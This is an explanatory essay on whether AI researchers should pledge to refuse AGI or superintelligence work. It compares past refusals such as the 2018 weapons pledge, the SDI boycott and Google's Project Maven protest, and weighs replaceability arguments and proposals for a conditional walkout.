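# Should AI researchers pledge to refuse work on AGI or superintelligence?

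## What a pledge would commit a researcher to, and who is asking for one

A refusal pledge is a person's public promise not to take part in a specified kind of work. In 2018 thousands of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers made one about lethal autonomous weapons. Some activists and researchers now argue that people with the skill to build artificial general intelligence should refuse to build it. How much a pledge would demand depends on its wording, and several terms it would need have no settled meaning.

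Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, but definitions differ in ways that affect what a pledge would rule out. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, means AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The protest group Stop AI means "smarter-than-human AI", but its demands also cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A researcher who refused all the work those demands cover would have had to leave the field's leading companies years ago. Under OpenAI's definition, the same researcher could still argue that nobody has built AGI yet.

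Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable models. Capabilities work makes AI systems more powerful, and safety work tries to make them controllable and well behaved.

### Four acts that people confuse

A researcher who signs a call for government action puts their name on a list and perhaps has an awkward conversation with a manager, but their job stays the same.

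Promising personally to refuse is a bigger step, because it limits what the signer may work on regardless of what others do. It is one form of the position that the blogger Scott Alexander called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA) in 2026. A conditional pledge takes effect only once enough others have made the same promise, so its signers continue their work as before until then.

Resigning also differs from pledging because it ends one job without ruling out others. A person can resign from one lab and join another the following week, while a student who has never worked at a lab can promise never to do so. A resignation can also come with an appeal to others. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and called on other lab employees to follow.

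### The 2018 weapons pledge

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced it that July at an AI conference in Stockholm. The pledge commits signers to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. The signers wanted governments to pass strong laws, and promised to hold themselves to a high standard until then.

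More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch, according to *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018). Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, and its head, Demis Hassabis, signed as an individual. So did Elon Musk and two of the best-known academics in the field, Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The Future of Life Institute now counts 5,218 signatures.

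The 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons has no enforcement mechanism. It sets no penalty and no duty to report, and it appoints nobody to decide whether a given project counts. Signing means typing a name into a web form. Most signers probably gave up little, since a university lecturer was unlikely ever to be offered work on autonomous weapons. Staff at a frontier lab would have to give up their current work to keep a pledge against AGI, so the 2018 turnout is a poor guide to how many of them would sign.

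In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) came closest to asking whether researchers would act on such a conviction if it put their own jobs at risk. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on them. The team then asked everyone who opposed such work, strongly or somewhat, what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Three quarters said they would avoid the project themselves, and 42% (31% of researchers overall) said they would resign or threaten to resign.

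The 31% figure is large, but it comes from answers to a hypothetical question and combines people who would quit with people who would only threaten to. Respondents were also more likely to work in universities than people who did not answer the emailed survey. They objected much more to building weapons than to working for the military, with only 6% strongly opposed to work on military logistics. Zhang and colleagues asked about quitting only in connection with military and intelligence projects, so their figures don't show how many researchers would quit over AGI.

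Governments have still not passed the laws that the signers wanted. Formal UN talks on these weapons began after a conference in December 2016. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to more talks but made no firm commitment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most states favoured a legally binding agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), but the United States and Russia were reluctant. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed their opposition for the failure to agree on a treaty mandate.

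The 2018 pledge leaves open whether selling a general-purpose model to a military that might put it into a weapon counts as "support", and nobody is responsible for deciding. The question matters for Google DeepMind, which signed the pledge, because in 2026 Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement with the Pentagon that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter that year urging their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

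### Two documents that are not refusal pledges

The Future of Life Institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, counted five Nobel laureates among the first 50,000 signers, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015. Signers made no promise about their own work, and Leo Gao, who signed while on the technical staff of OpenAI, was still there nine months later.

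Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI, objected at the time that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball was talking about government policy, but his remark applies even better to a personal pledge, because the signer personally has to give something up.

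"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is an open letter from employees of frontier AI labs. It had 1,134 signers on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a list copied from its site (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both companies endorsed it. Its main request is that the U.S. government "support an international effort" to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (full text in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). As The Decoder noted, the letter does not call for a stop or even a pause.

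So the signers asked for a way to slow AI development while continuing to work on it. Gao, who also signed this letter, explained in a comment Mowshowitz quotes that no individual actor is willing to stop alone, so survival depends on coordination. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, is still looking for big improvements in training. He used to wish they were easier to find, but added, "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Signers made up an estimated 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn headcounts. Almost a quarter of the first day's signers withheld their names, which suggests that even signing the letter felt risky to them. Publicly promising to refuse the work would take much more courage.

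### Does the weapons model carry over?

The 2018 signers could state what they were refusing because a weapon has a definite use. Conn defined the weapons as systems that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. This definition excluded drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A computer vision specialist could sign and continue to publish in the field.

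AGI research has no such clear boundary. The people who train a frontier model use much the same networks, training methods and chips as people who build a translation tool, and customers use the model long before anyone agrees to call it general. If a pledge borrowed the 2018 wording and its signers promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development of AGI, it would be unclear what work they had to refuse.

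The pledge most clearly covers a pretraining researcher at a frontier lab, who works on the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Even this researcher could reply that the next model will not be AGI, and could say the same about the one after that. Moving to a university would not clearly satisfy the pledge if the researcher kept publishing methods that the labs then used. *Take action*, by the campaign group PauseAI, advises people with an idea for making AI systems ten times faster not to build it, spread it or talk about it.

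It is harder to say whether a pledge would cover a safety researcher at the same lab. The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that this person's work also contributes to AGI development. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and engineers train the model towards the answers raters preferred. This method helps control what a model produces, but it was also a breakthrough in making chatbots that people would pay for. Developers can likewise use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improving performance.

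A pledge could exempt safety work, but someone would have to define it. A 2016 survey of researchers counted work as safety research if its main aim was to reduce risks rather than to improve capabilities. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues switched to a broader description that covered work to make systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A great deal of ordinary product development meets that description, so a lab could relabel many of its staff as safety researchers. The 2016 definition is narrower, but each signer would have to judge their own motives.

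A broad reading of "support" would also cover an engineer who designs AI chips, because frontier training would stop without them. But the same chips can run weather models and analyze hospital scans, and the engineer may never learn what a particular customer does with them. Stop AI wants governments to track computer hardware like the supplies for nuclear weapons, so the group clearly regards chips as a point of control. However, it doesn't say what the engineer should do.

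A drafter could remove some of this vagueness by putting a number in the pledge. Stop AI proposes limiting the computation used to train a model, starting at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what GPT-4 took. A signer could promise not to help train any model that exceeds the limit. But as algorithms improve, developers can get the same abilities from less computation, and Stop AI concedes that its limit would have to come down. As a precaution, it proposes a limit of 10<sup>12</sup> operations for neural networks, which many student projects would exceed.

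A pledge could instead name the employers to avoid. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* ends with the advice to avoid any organisation that is explicitly trying to build AGI. This rule is crude, because it covers a lab's safety researchers and receptionists but not a professor whose paper the lab uses. But outsiders can check where a signer works. Since no one is appointed to judge whether signers keep a pledge of this kind, a rule that outsiders can check is probably more useful than a more precise one that only the signer can apply.

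### What the campaigners ask of lab employees

The groups that most want AGI development to stop direct most of their demands at governments. PauseAI calls for an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It also has a short list for people who work in AI, which begins "Don't work towards superintelligence". The rest of the list is about talking to managers and colleagues, holding a seminar on AI safety and signing a statement on AI risk, and it does not tell anyone to resign.

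Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, a separate organisation, is blunter. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (April 2025), Elmore told people who had joined frontier labs in the hope of influencing them that they were deluded, and wrote, "Wake up and quit."

Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls Stop AI the most radical of the protest groups. Stop AI wants governments to shut down general-purpose AI, destroy the existing models, disband the companies that make them and ban the work permanently. At a protest in April 2025, it demanded that OpenAI close. The group's written proposal contains no request to employees.

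One hunger striker has appealed more directly to the people doing the work. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and called on the company's employees, as well as its management, to stop. Michael Trazzi also went on hunger strike, outside Google DeepMind's London office, and demanded that Hassabis say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if the other leading labs did so too. He was asking for a conditional pledge from the company rather than from individual researchers.

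The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, also looks to governments first. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called in 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, thought that "Pacing the Frontier" was still "softpedaling", in comments that Mowshowitz reprinted. He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. He was criticizing how mildly the signers described the danger, not their staying in their jobs. Soares has pressed lab researchers who would prefer a worldwide stop to say so in public, and thinks that if their lab won't let them, they would do better to leave and publicly explain why.

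Outright appeals to quit mostly come from individuals. The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* even supplies a resignation email for readers to copy. Others on the page suggested a strike or a union, and one objected that a replacement would probably care less about the risks.

None of this is a personal pledge to refuse AGI work, and as of December 2026 there appears to be no such pledge with anything like the reach of the 2018 one. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign led by popular video creators, has a "pledge" section on its website, but its signers "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". Signers of the declaration in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI* want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A researcher can sign both and keep working at a frontier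 lab.

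## Does it matter that someone else would do the work?

The people who urge researchers to quit rarely set their argument out in steps. Written as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. Building AGI or superintelligence carries a serious risk of catastrophe, possibly including human extinction.
2. The people who would bear that risk have not consented to it.
3. A person may not knowingly contribute to a serious risk of catastrophe for people who have not consented.
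4. So a person who could help build AGI or superintelligence should refuse.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the person's own work contributes. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny that assumption or one of the premises.

### Who rejects the premises

Some researchers think the risk is too small to take seriously. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has for years dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. But *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal posted on a web forum in May 2026, cites a 2023 survey in which many leading researchers saw a non-negligible chance of extinction or permanent loss of human control. In the same survey, 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons. A person can be very concerned about something they think unlikely, though, so this figure doesn't show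 how many accept the first premise.

Others accept the risk and think the benefits outweigh it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that automated AI research could make advanced intelligence cheap for people everywhere and help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The company also admits that it does not yet know how to automate the whole process safely. OpenAI therefore accepts something close to the first premise but disagrees with the third, because it thinks a large enough benefit can justify working on something dangerous.

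The consent premise is too strong if it means that every person must agree, since that would have ruled out coal power and probably the car. Normally a government decides on behalf of the people at risk. OpenAI writes that whether to proceed must depend on "informed democratic choices about the benefits and risks". An opponent of refusal could reply that elected governments have already chosen, by letting the labs continue. That reply has some force in the United States, but very little for people in countries with no frontier lab and no say over American law, who would face the same catastrophe.

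The third premise is also too broad. As written, it would forbid an electrician from wiring a data centre and might forbid anyone from paying for a chatbot. Its defenders presumably mean skilled work that makes a real difference. But a researcher can then ask how much difference their work makes if someone equally skilled is ready to take the job.

### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams published the best-known case of this kind in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells it closely. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job, and poor health limits his options. His wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare.

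George says he cannot accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man replies that he isn't keen on it either, but George's refusal won't make the job or the laboratory disappear. In Williams's text he adds that the job would go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and would push the research along faster. The older man is offering George the job partly because this rival's zeal alarms him.

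Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. Williams argued that a utilitarian must tell George to take the job and must find the answer obvious, since George's family gains an income and the weapons research goes more slowly. Williams doubted that this answer was even right. He held that people are specially responsible for their own actions, as opposed to other people's. People also have what he called projects and commitments, which give their lives direction. If George must abandon his deepest commitment whenever other people's plans change which act has the best consequences, his actions no longer come from his own convictions, which Williams called an attack on his integrity.

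In Williams's example, George's reason to refuse work on chemical weapons comes from his own convictions, which his rival doesn't share. Williams did not conclude that nobody may do such work. The case therefore supports refusal by a researcher who already believes that building AGI is wrong, but it gives a colleague without that belief no reason to sign a pledge.

A frontier researcher's position resembles George's. The work will continue without them, an eager replacement may be available, and friends may tell them that refusing is self-indulgent. But George is in poor health and his family is struggling, while most people with an offer from a frontier lab could earn a good living elsewhere, so it is easier to ask them to refuse. On the other hand, chemical weapons exist to hurt people, whereas a catastrophe from AGI would be a side effect that the labs are trying to avoid. Williams's example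 also has George deciding alone, so it doesn't cover the possibility that hundreds of colleagues at a large lab could refuse at the same time.

### The replaceability argument

The most careful defence of taking the job comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she turned the post down, a slightly less able doctor would take it and save nine, so Sophie makes a difference of one life a week.

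MacAskill then applies the same reasoning to jobs that do harm. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. Someone else would otherwise have done the job, so her taking it probably adds no carbon dioxide to the air, and the charity gains. MacAskill concludes that such a career can be better than a harmless one that pays less. He accepts that Williams may be right about George, but thinks many cases are different. Some people have no deep commitment against the industry, and others have misunderstood their own commitment. A climate campaigner who wants less warming might serve that aim best from inside an oil company. He cites Friedrich Engels, who hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to fund Karl Marx.

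This argument is a much weaker defence of ordinary capabilities work than it first appears. In MacAskill's examples, the good comes from donating the earnings or from doing the job less harmfully than a replacement would. He cites Oskar Schindler, who used the profits from his munitions factories to save 1,200 Jews and deliberately ran the factories inefficiently. A pretraining researcher who works as hard as possible and keeps the salary provides neither benefit. MacAskill also accepts that causing a harm is worse than failing to produce an equal benefit. He doubts, for example, that it would be right to bomb a factory to save 101 people if the bombing would kill 100 civilians as a side effect.

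80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, made replaceability one of its early ideas and later apologised for overselling it. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) points out that the argument shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks. It doesn't show how much smaller, and half of a great deal of harm is still a great deal of harm. An employer may fail to find anyone suitable at the same salary. The person it wanted most may also be much better than the next candidate. This second point is awkward for AI researchers, because the people whom labs compete hardest to hire are the least able to say that their work makes no difference. (Whether the next candidate would also be less careful is a separate matter.)

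Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticised comparing a worker only with their direct replacement, because filling one job usually opens another. If a lab replaces someone who resigns with a researcher from a rival lab, the rival has a vacancy. If it hires a physicist who had never worked on AI, physics loses a researcher and the number of people building AGI stays the same. The effect of a resignation depends on the whole chain of moves, which the person resigning will almost never know.

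80,000 Hours also objects that, under most moral theories in which consequences aren't all that matters, it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them anyway. On such a theory, a willing replacement doesn't excuse a researcher for doing harmful work, regardless of the numbers above.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Suppose a researcher contributes 0.1% of a lab's progress in a year, or 0.37 days of progress. The researcher leaves, the post stays empty for three months, and the lab then hires someone 90% as good.

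- The empty quarter costs the lab 0.25 × 0.37, or about 0.09 days.
- The weaker replacement costs it 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.37, or about 0.03 days.
- The total for the first year is about 0.12 days, or a little under three hours.

If nobody replaced the researcher, the delay would be the full 0.37 days. On these figures, replacement removes about two thirds of it. The delay is tiny with or without a replacement, so a researcher deciding alone could reasonably conclude that leaving won't change when AGI arrives.

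Suppose that 500 such people leave together, the lab replaces none of them that year, and their contributions add up. The lab would lose about 183 days, or six months. If it filled every post on the terms above, it would still lose about two months. Adding up contributions is a crude method, though. The loss could be smaller if managers moved the remaining staff to the most valuable projects, or larger if a whole team left behind a system that nobody else understands.

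A rival lab limits the effect further. If the rival was three months behind and kept its own staff, it would take the lead, and the most advanced AI would arrive three months late instead of six. That gap is plausible, since a commenter on the May 2026 proposal estimated that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leaders. A mass resignation from one company therefore hurts that company much more than it slows the field.

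The calculation may also explain why each researcher finds the effect easy to dismiss. In the example, 500 people could each truthfully say that their work was worth less than half a day, although together they produced half of the lab's progress. People can also feel wholly responsible for the good they do with their earnings while responsibility for the harm feels shared and less personal, according to a post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre that criticised MacAskill's argument as applied to finance.

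### "It will be built anyway"

The inevitability of AGI wouldn't by itself make refusal futile, though people often extend the replaceability argument to claim that it would. Even if someone will eventually build AGI, it may still be undecided who will build it, when, and how safe it will be. A delay of a few years could give researchers time to find better ways of controlling AI systems. It also matters whether the first developer is a company under legal supervision or a military programme that answers to almost nobody.

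Delay isn't automatically good. If careful labs stopped and careless ones continued, AGI could arrive later but in worse hands. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American labs and policymakers fear ceding the frontier to China. That is a serious objection to one country stopping alone, but a weaker one to a single researcher leaving, since one resignation would have almost no effect on a country's lead.

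Believing that the work is inevitable also helps make it so. Each lab races because it expects the others to, and its racing confirms their expectations. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that even Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the industry to slow down. A slowdown would become more likely if enough people in such positions believed it was possible.

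Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. A promise to stop if the other side stops is then unreliable, because each side has a reason to break it. In an assurance game, each side prefers to stop if it can be sure the other will too, so a conditional promise can work.

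The companies may well be in a prisoner's dilemma, since a lab that kept going while its competitors paused could take the whole market. Many of their employees, including Leo Gao, appear to be in an assurance game, so they have a reason to keep a joint promise even where their employer would have a reason to break one.

### How much do the labs still need people?

A refusal slows a lab only if the lab needs the person's work, and AI systems do a growing share of that work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents, working without human help, completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs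 but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise could reflect a better choice of tasks.

These percentages don't measure the share of researchers OpenAI could do without, because they cover tasks that a person had already chosen to hand over, and choosing the task is part of the job. In September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed credited humans with the sampled ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights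 about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

Asked a hypothetical question in a survey, the median OpenAI researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. This suggests that if some researchers left, those who stayed would have a great deal of help. Losing 40% of the staff would still slow the work, because the team already has the agents and would simply be smaller. In the invented example above, if agents covered half of the missing work, the departure of 500 people would set the lab back three months instead of six.

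Evidence from Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR, a group that tests what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models.

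For a while, automation could give the remaining human experts more leverage. As agents take over the routine work, progress depends more on the tasks they can't yet do, which OpenAI expects to become the important bottlenecks. The few people who decide which experiments deserve a huge training run may be harder to replace in 2026 than they were in 2023. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, human researchers will mostly lose the ability to slow the labs by refusing to work, so a pledge that depends on slowing them has perhaps a year or two to work.

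A refusal, especially a narrow one, also has less effect because the computing power it frees can go to other models. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. In the following week, its reinforcement-learning teams used 59.2% less computing power on Astra-class models, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers who refused to work on one dangerous model could expect a similar shift of computing power to other models.

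### A pledge that waits for others

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published in May 2026, is the most direct attempt to answer the objection that refusing is futile because someone else would do the work. It proposes a conditional pledge, partly inspired by biologists' moratorium on mirror life. Each signer would agree to stop capabilities work for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier lab signed too, with both numbers left open. The labs would be OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

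A signer could walk away without resigning, by taking a holiday or unpaid leave, walking out against company policy, or coming to work and doing only safety research. The proposal starts with a survey to find out whether lab employees would accept some version of the pledge. If enough would, a secure website would collect signatures under real names and check where each person worked. It would keep the names secret until every lab reached the threshold. Until then, the public would see only tallies with the labs' names removed, such as 27 people at one and 98 at another.

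This design addresses the main weakness of refusing alone. Nobody has to make a sacrifice that changes nothing, and the leading labs would all slow at once, so the nearest rival couldn't take the lead. On the invented figures, 500 people staying away for three months would delay each lab by about six weeks. That is a short delay, but governments would find it hard to ignore a simultaneous walkout at seven companies. The author thinks that even an untriggered pledge could be useful, because the tallies would show how many researchers were willing to make a personal sacrifice.

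The barriers are severe. Signers could lose their jobs, and some have no savings. Researchers on H-1B visas who lost their jobs would have 60 days to find another sponsor. Staff at the Chinese labs might face state scrutiny as well as dismissal. The website would also have to confirm that signers worked at a lab without alerting the lab, and the author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address.

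Because every lab must reach the threshold, too few signatures at any one of the seven would block the walkout everywhere. Dropping the Chinese labs would make the threshold easier to meet, but Western signers would then face the objection about China again. The author asks readers whether a version without Chinese researchers would still be worthwhile.

A conditional pledge also fits badly with Williams's reason for refusing. George's refusal of the weapons job doesn't depend on how many other chemists refuse it. A researcher who thinks the work is wrong in itself would find it hard to justify continuing until N people had signed. The pledge suits people who object mainly to the work's consequences and would stop if stopping did some good.

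So far it is only a proposal. Its author could not lead the project and offered it to anyone who wanted to take it up. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run the survey or built the website.

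## What earlier refusals achieved

Nobody has tried a refusal pledge against AGI on any significant scale, so the best evidence on whether one would be merely symbolic comes from people who refused other work. A refusal can deprive a project of labour it needs, make an employer change its policy, or shift public opinion and the law. Past refusals rarely deprived a project of much labour. They more often changed employers' policies, though some employers later reversed those changes.

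### The Star Wars pledge

In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, to research ways of shooting down nuclear missiles. Its science office began recruiting university researchers in the spring of 1985, received some 3,000 inquiries and described the response as overwhelming. That claim helped to provoke the pledge. According to Physics Today, two young physicists, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, began collecting signatures from faculty in mid-June. Organisers later merged their petition with others.

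The signers called the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", according to passages reproduced by the American Physical Society. They also encouraged others to refuse. They argued that anyone who took the money would lend their university's name to the programme when its backers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. The signers hoped to persuade the public and Congress to withdraw their support.

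By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. That October the organisers counted nearly 7,000 signers, including nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading departments. The October figures come from a Christian Science Monitor report quoted alongside Thompson, Lawler and colleagues' *Statement on Star Wars* (1985), a similar protest by Berkeley computer scientists.

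Many signers probably gave up little. APS's *Interface with the Public*, an ethics exercise for physicists, asks whether it is misleading for a graduate student to pledge not to take SDI money when a supervisor's grant already pays for the research. Scientists at industrial and national laboratories had more to lose. Their petition asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but contained no pledge. Physics Today explained that laboratory staff had little control over where their money came from, so for some of them a pledge might have meant promising to resign. Staff at frontier AI labs are in much the same position, and "Pacing the Frontier" also appealed to government.

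The pledge did not leave the programme short of workers. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, replied that very little SDI research was basic research and that only a small percentage of engineers and technical staff had signed. The share of physics research funded by SDI and the Pentagon kept rising as people signed the pledge.

The pledge did more to show that physicists disliked the programme. NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* reports that this was the declared purpose at Princeton, where a majority of the physics and mathematics faculties signed. A separate poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists found that 54% thought SDI a step in the wrong direction and 29% disagreed. But 77% favoured basic laboratory research on it, so the signers were refusing money for work that most of their colleagues found acceptable. Public opinion barely changed, with the share of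 Americans who thought a Star Wars system could work falling from 62% in January 1985, before the pledge, to 58% in November.

Congress repeatedly gave SDI less than the administration wanted, but the programme's annual budget more than doubled between 1985 and 1987. In 1993 the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office and shifted its focus to defending against shorter-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the physical society had published an expert report on lasers and similar weapons. Gwynne reported in The Scientist that the report cast doubt on several of the programme's basic assumptions. The pledge may have made Congress more sceptical, but nobody can separate its influence from that of the report, the cost or the end of the Cold War.

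Researchers who refused also risked losing Pentagon funding. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate in 1985 that he was not keen to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research. Some people who disliked SDI also objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina shared the signers' concern about the programme's goals but urged extreme caution about restricting university research.

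### Rotblat and mirror life

At the end of 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, after learning that Germany had given up its own bomb programme. The work continued without him. He publicly said he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues didn't know his real reason and couldn't follow his example. His influence came from decades of later campaigning, much of it through the Pugwash conferences on arms control, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

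The halt to mirror life research is the best example of scientists withholding labour. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned that bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody make such bacteria. Some of them, including the biologist Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Very few people had the skills to make one, and several of them were among those refusing. But a working mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away, and no company depended on making one. AI researchers, by contrast, would have to stop work that already earns their employers billions.

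### Google's promise not to build weapons

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. That June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

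This was a real change in Google's policy, and it is hard to explain without the protest. A dozen resignations could not have crippled Google, so its managers were presumably reacting to the size of the petition, the bad publicity and the prospect of more people leaving. The effect on the Pentagon was much smaller. Google completed its contract and other contractors continued Maven, as one would expect from the replaceability argument.

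The promise lasted less than seven years, until Google removed the clause on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI. About 200 DeepMind employees had asked the company in May 2024 to end its military contracts, without success. In April 2026 Google agreed to a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. Hundreds of its employees had signed an open letter condemning the deal, according to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026).

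Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes appealing to senior managers, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, and proposing a framework that the company never evaluated. Google signed the deal, and Turner left. The protesters may have had less leverage than in 2018 because six other AI companies also reached agreements with the Pentagon. Google had also shown that it would punish some protests when it dismissed dozens of employees in 2024 after sit-ins over Project Nimbus, its cloud computing contract with Israel.

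Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the Pentagon announcement, and resigned in October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity. In her resignation letter, she objected to military work but also to the "general purpose AI we are racing to develop", so her departure was partly a refusal of AGI work, though for different reasons from the usual ones.

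Liguori's departure did not end the military contracts, but she did change how the company treated critics. She published a DeepMind employment contract that banned staff for life from criticising the company. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google replied that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that by 1 December the company was also looking to amend the older contracts.

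### The London union drive

None of these protesters had a contractual right to refuse a project on ethical grounds and keep their jobs. DeepMind's union organisers want that right. They are mainly concerned about military uses, especially systems that automate killing, but the same right could in principle protect a researcher who refused to train a more powerful model.

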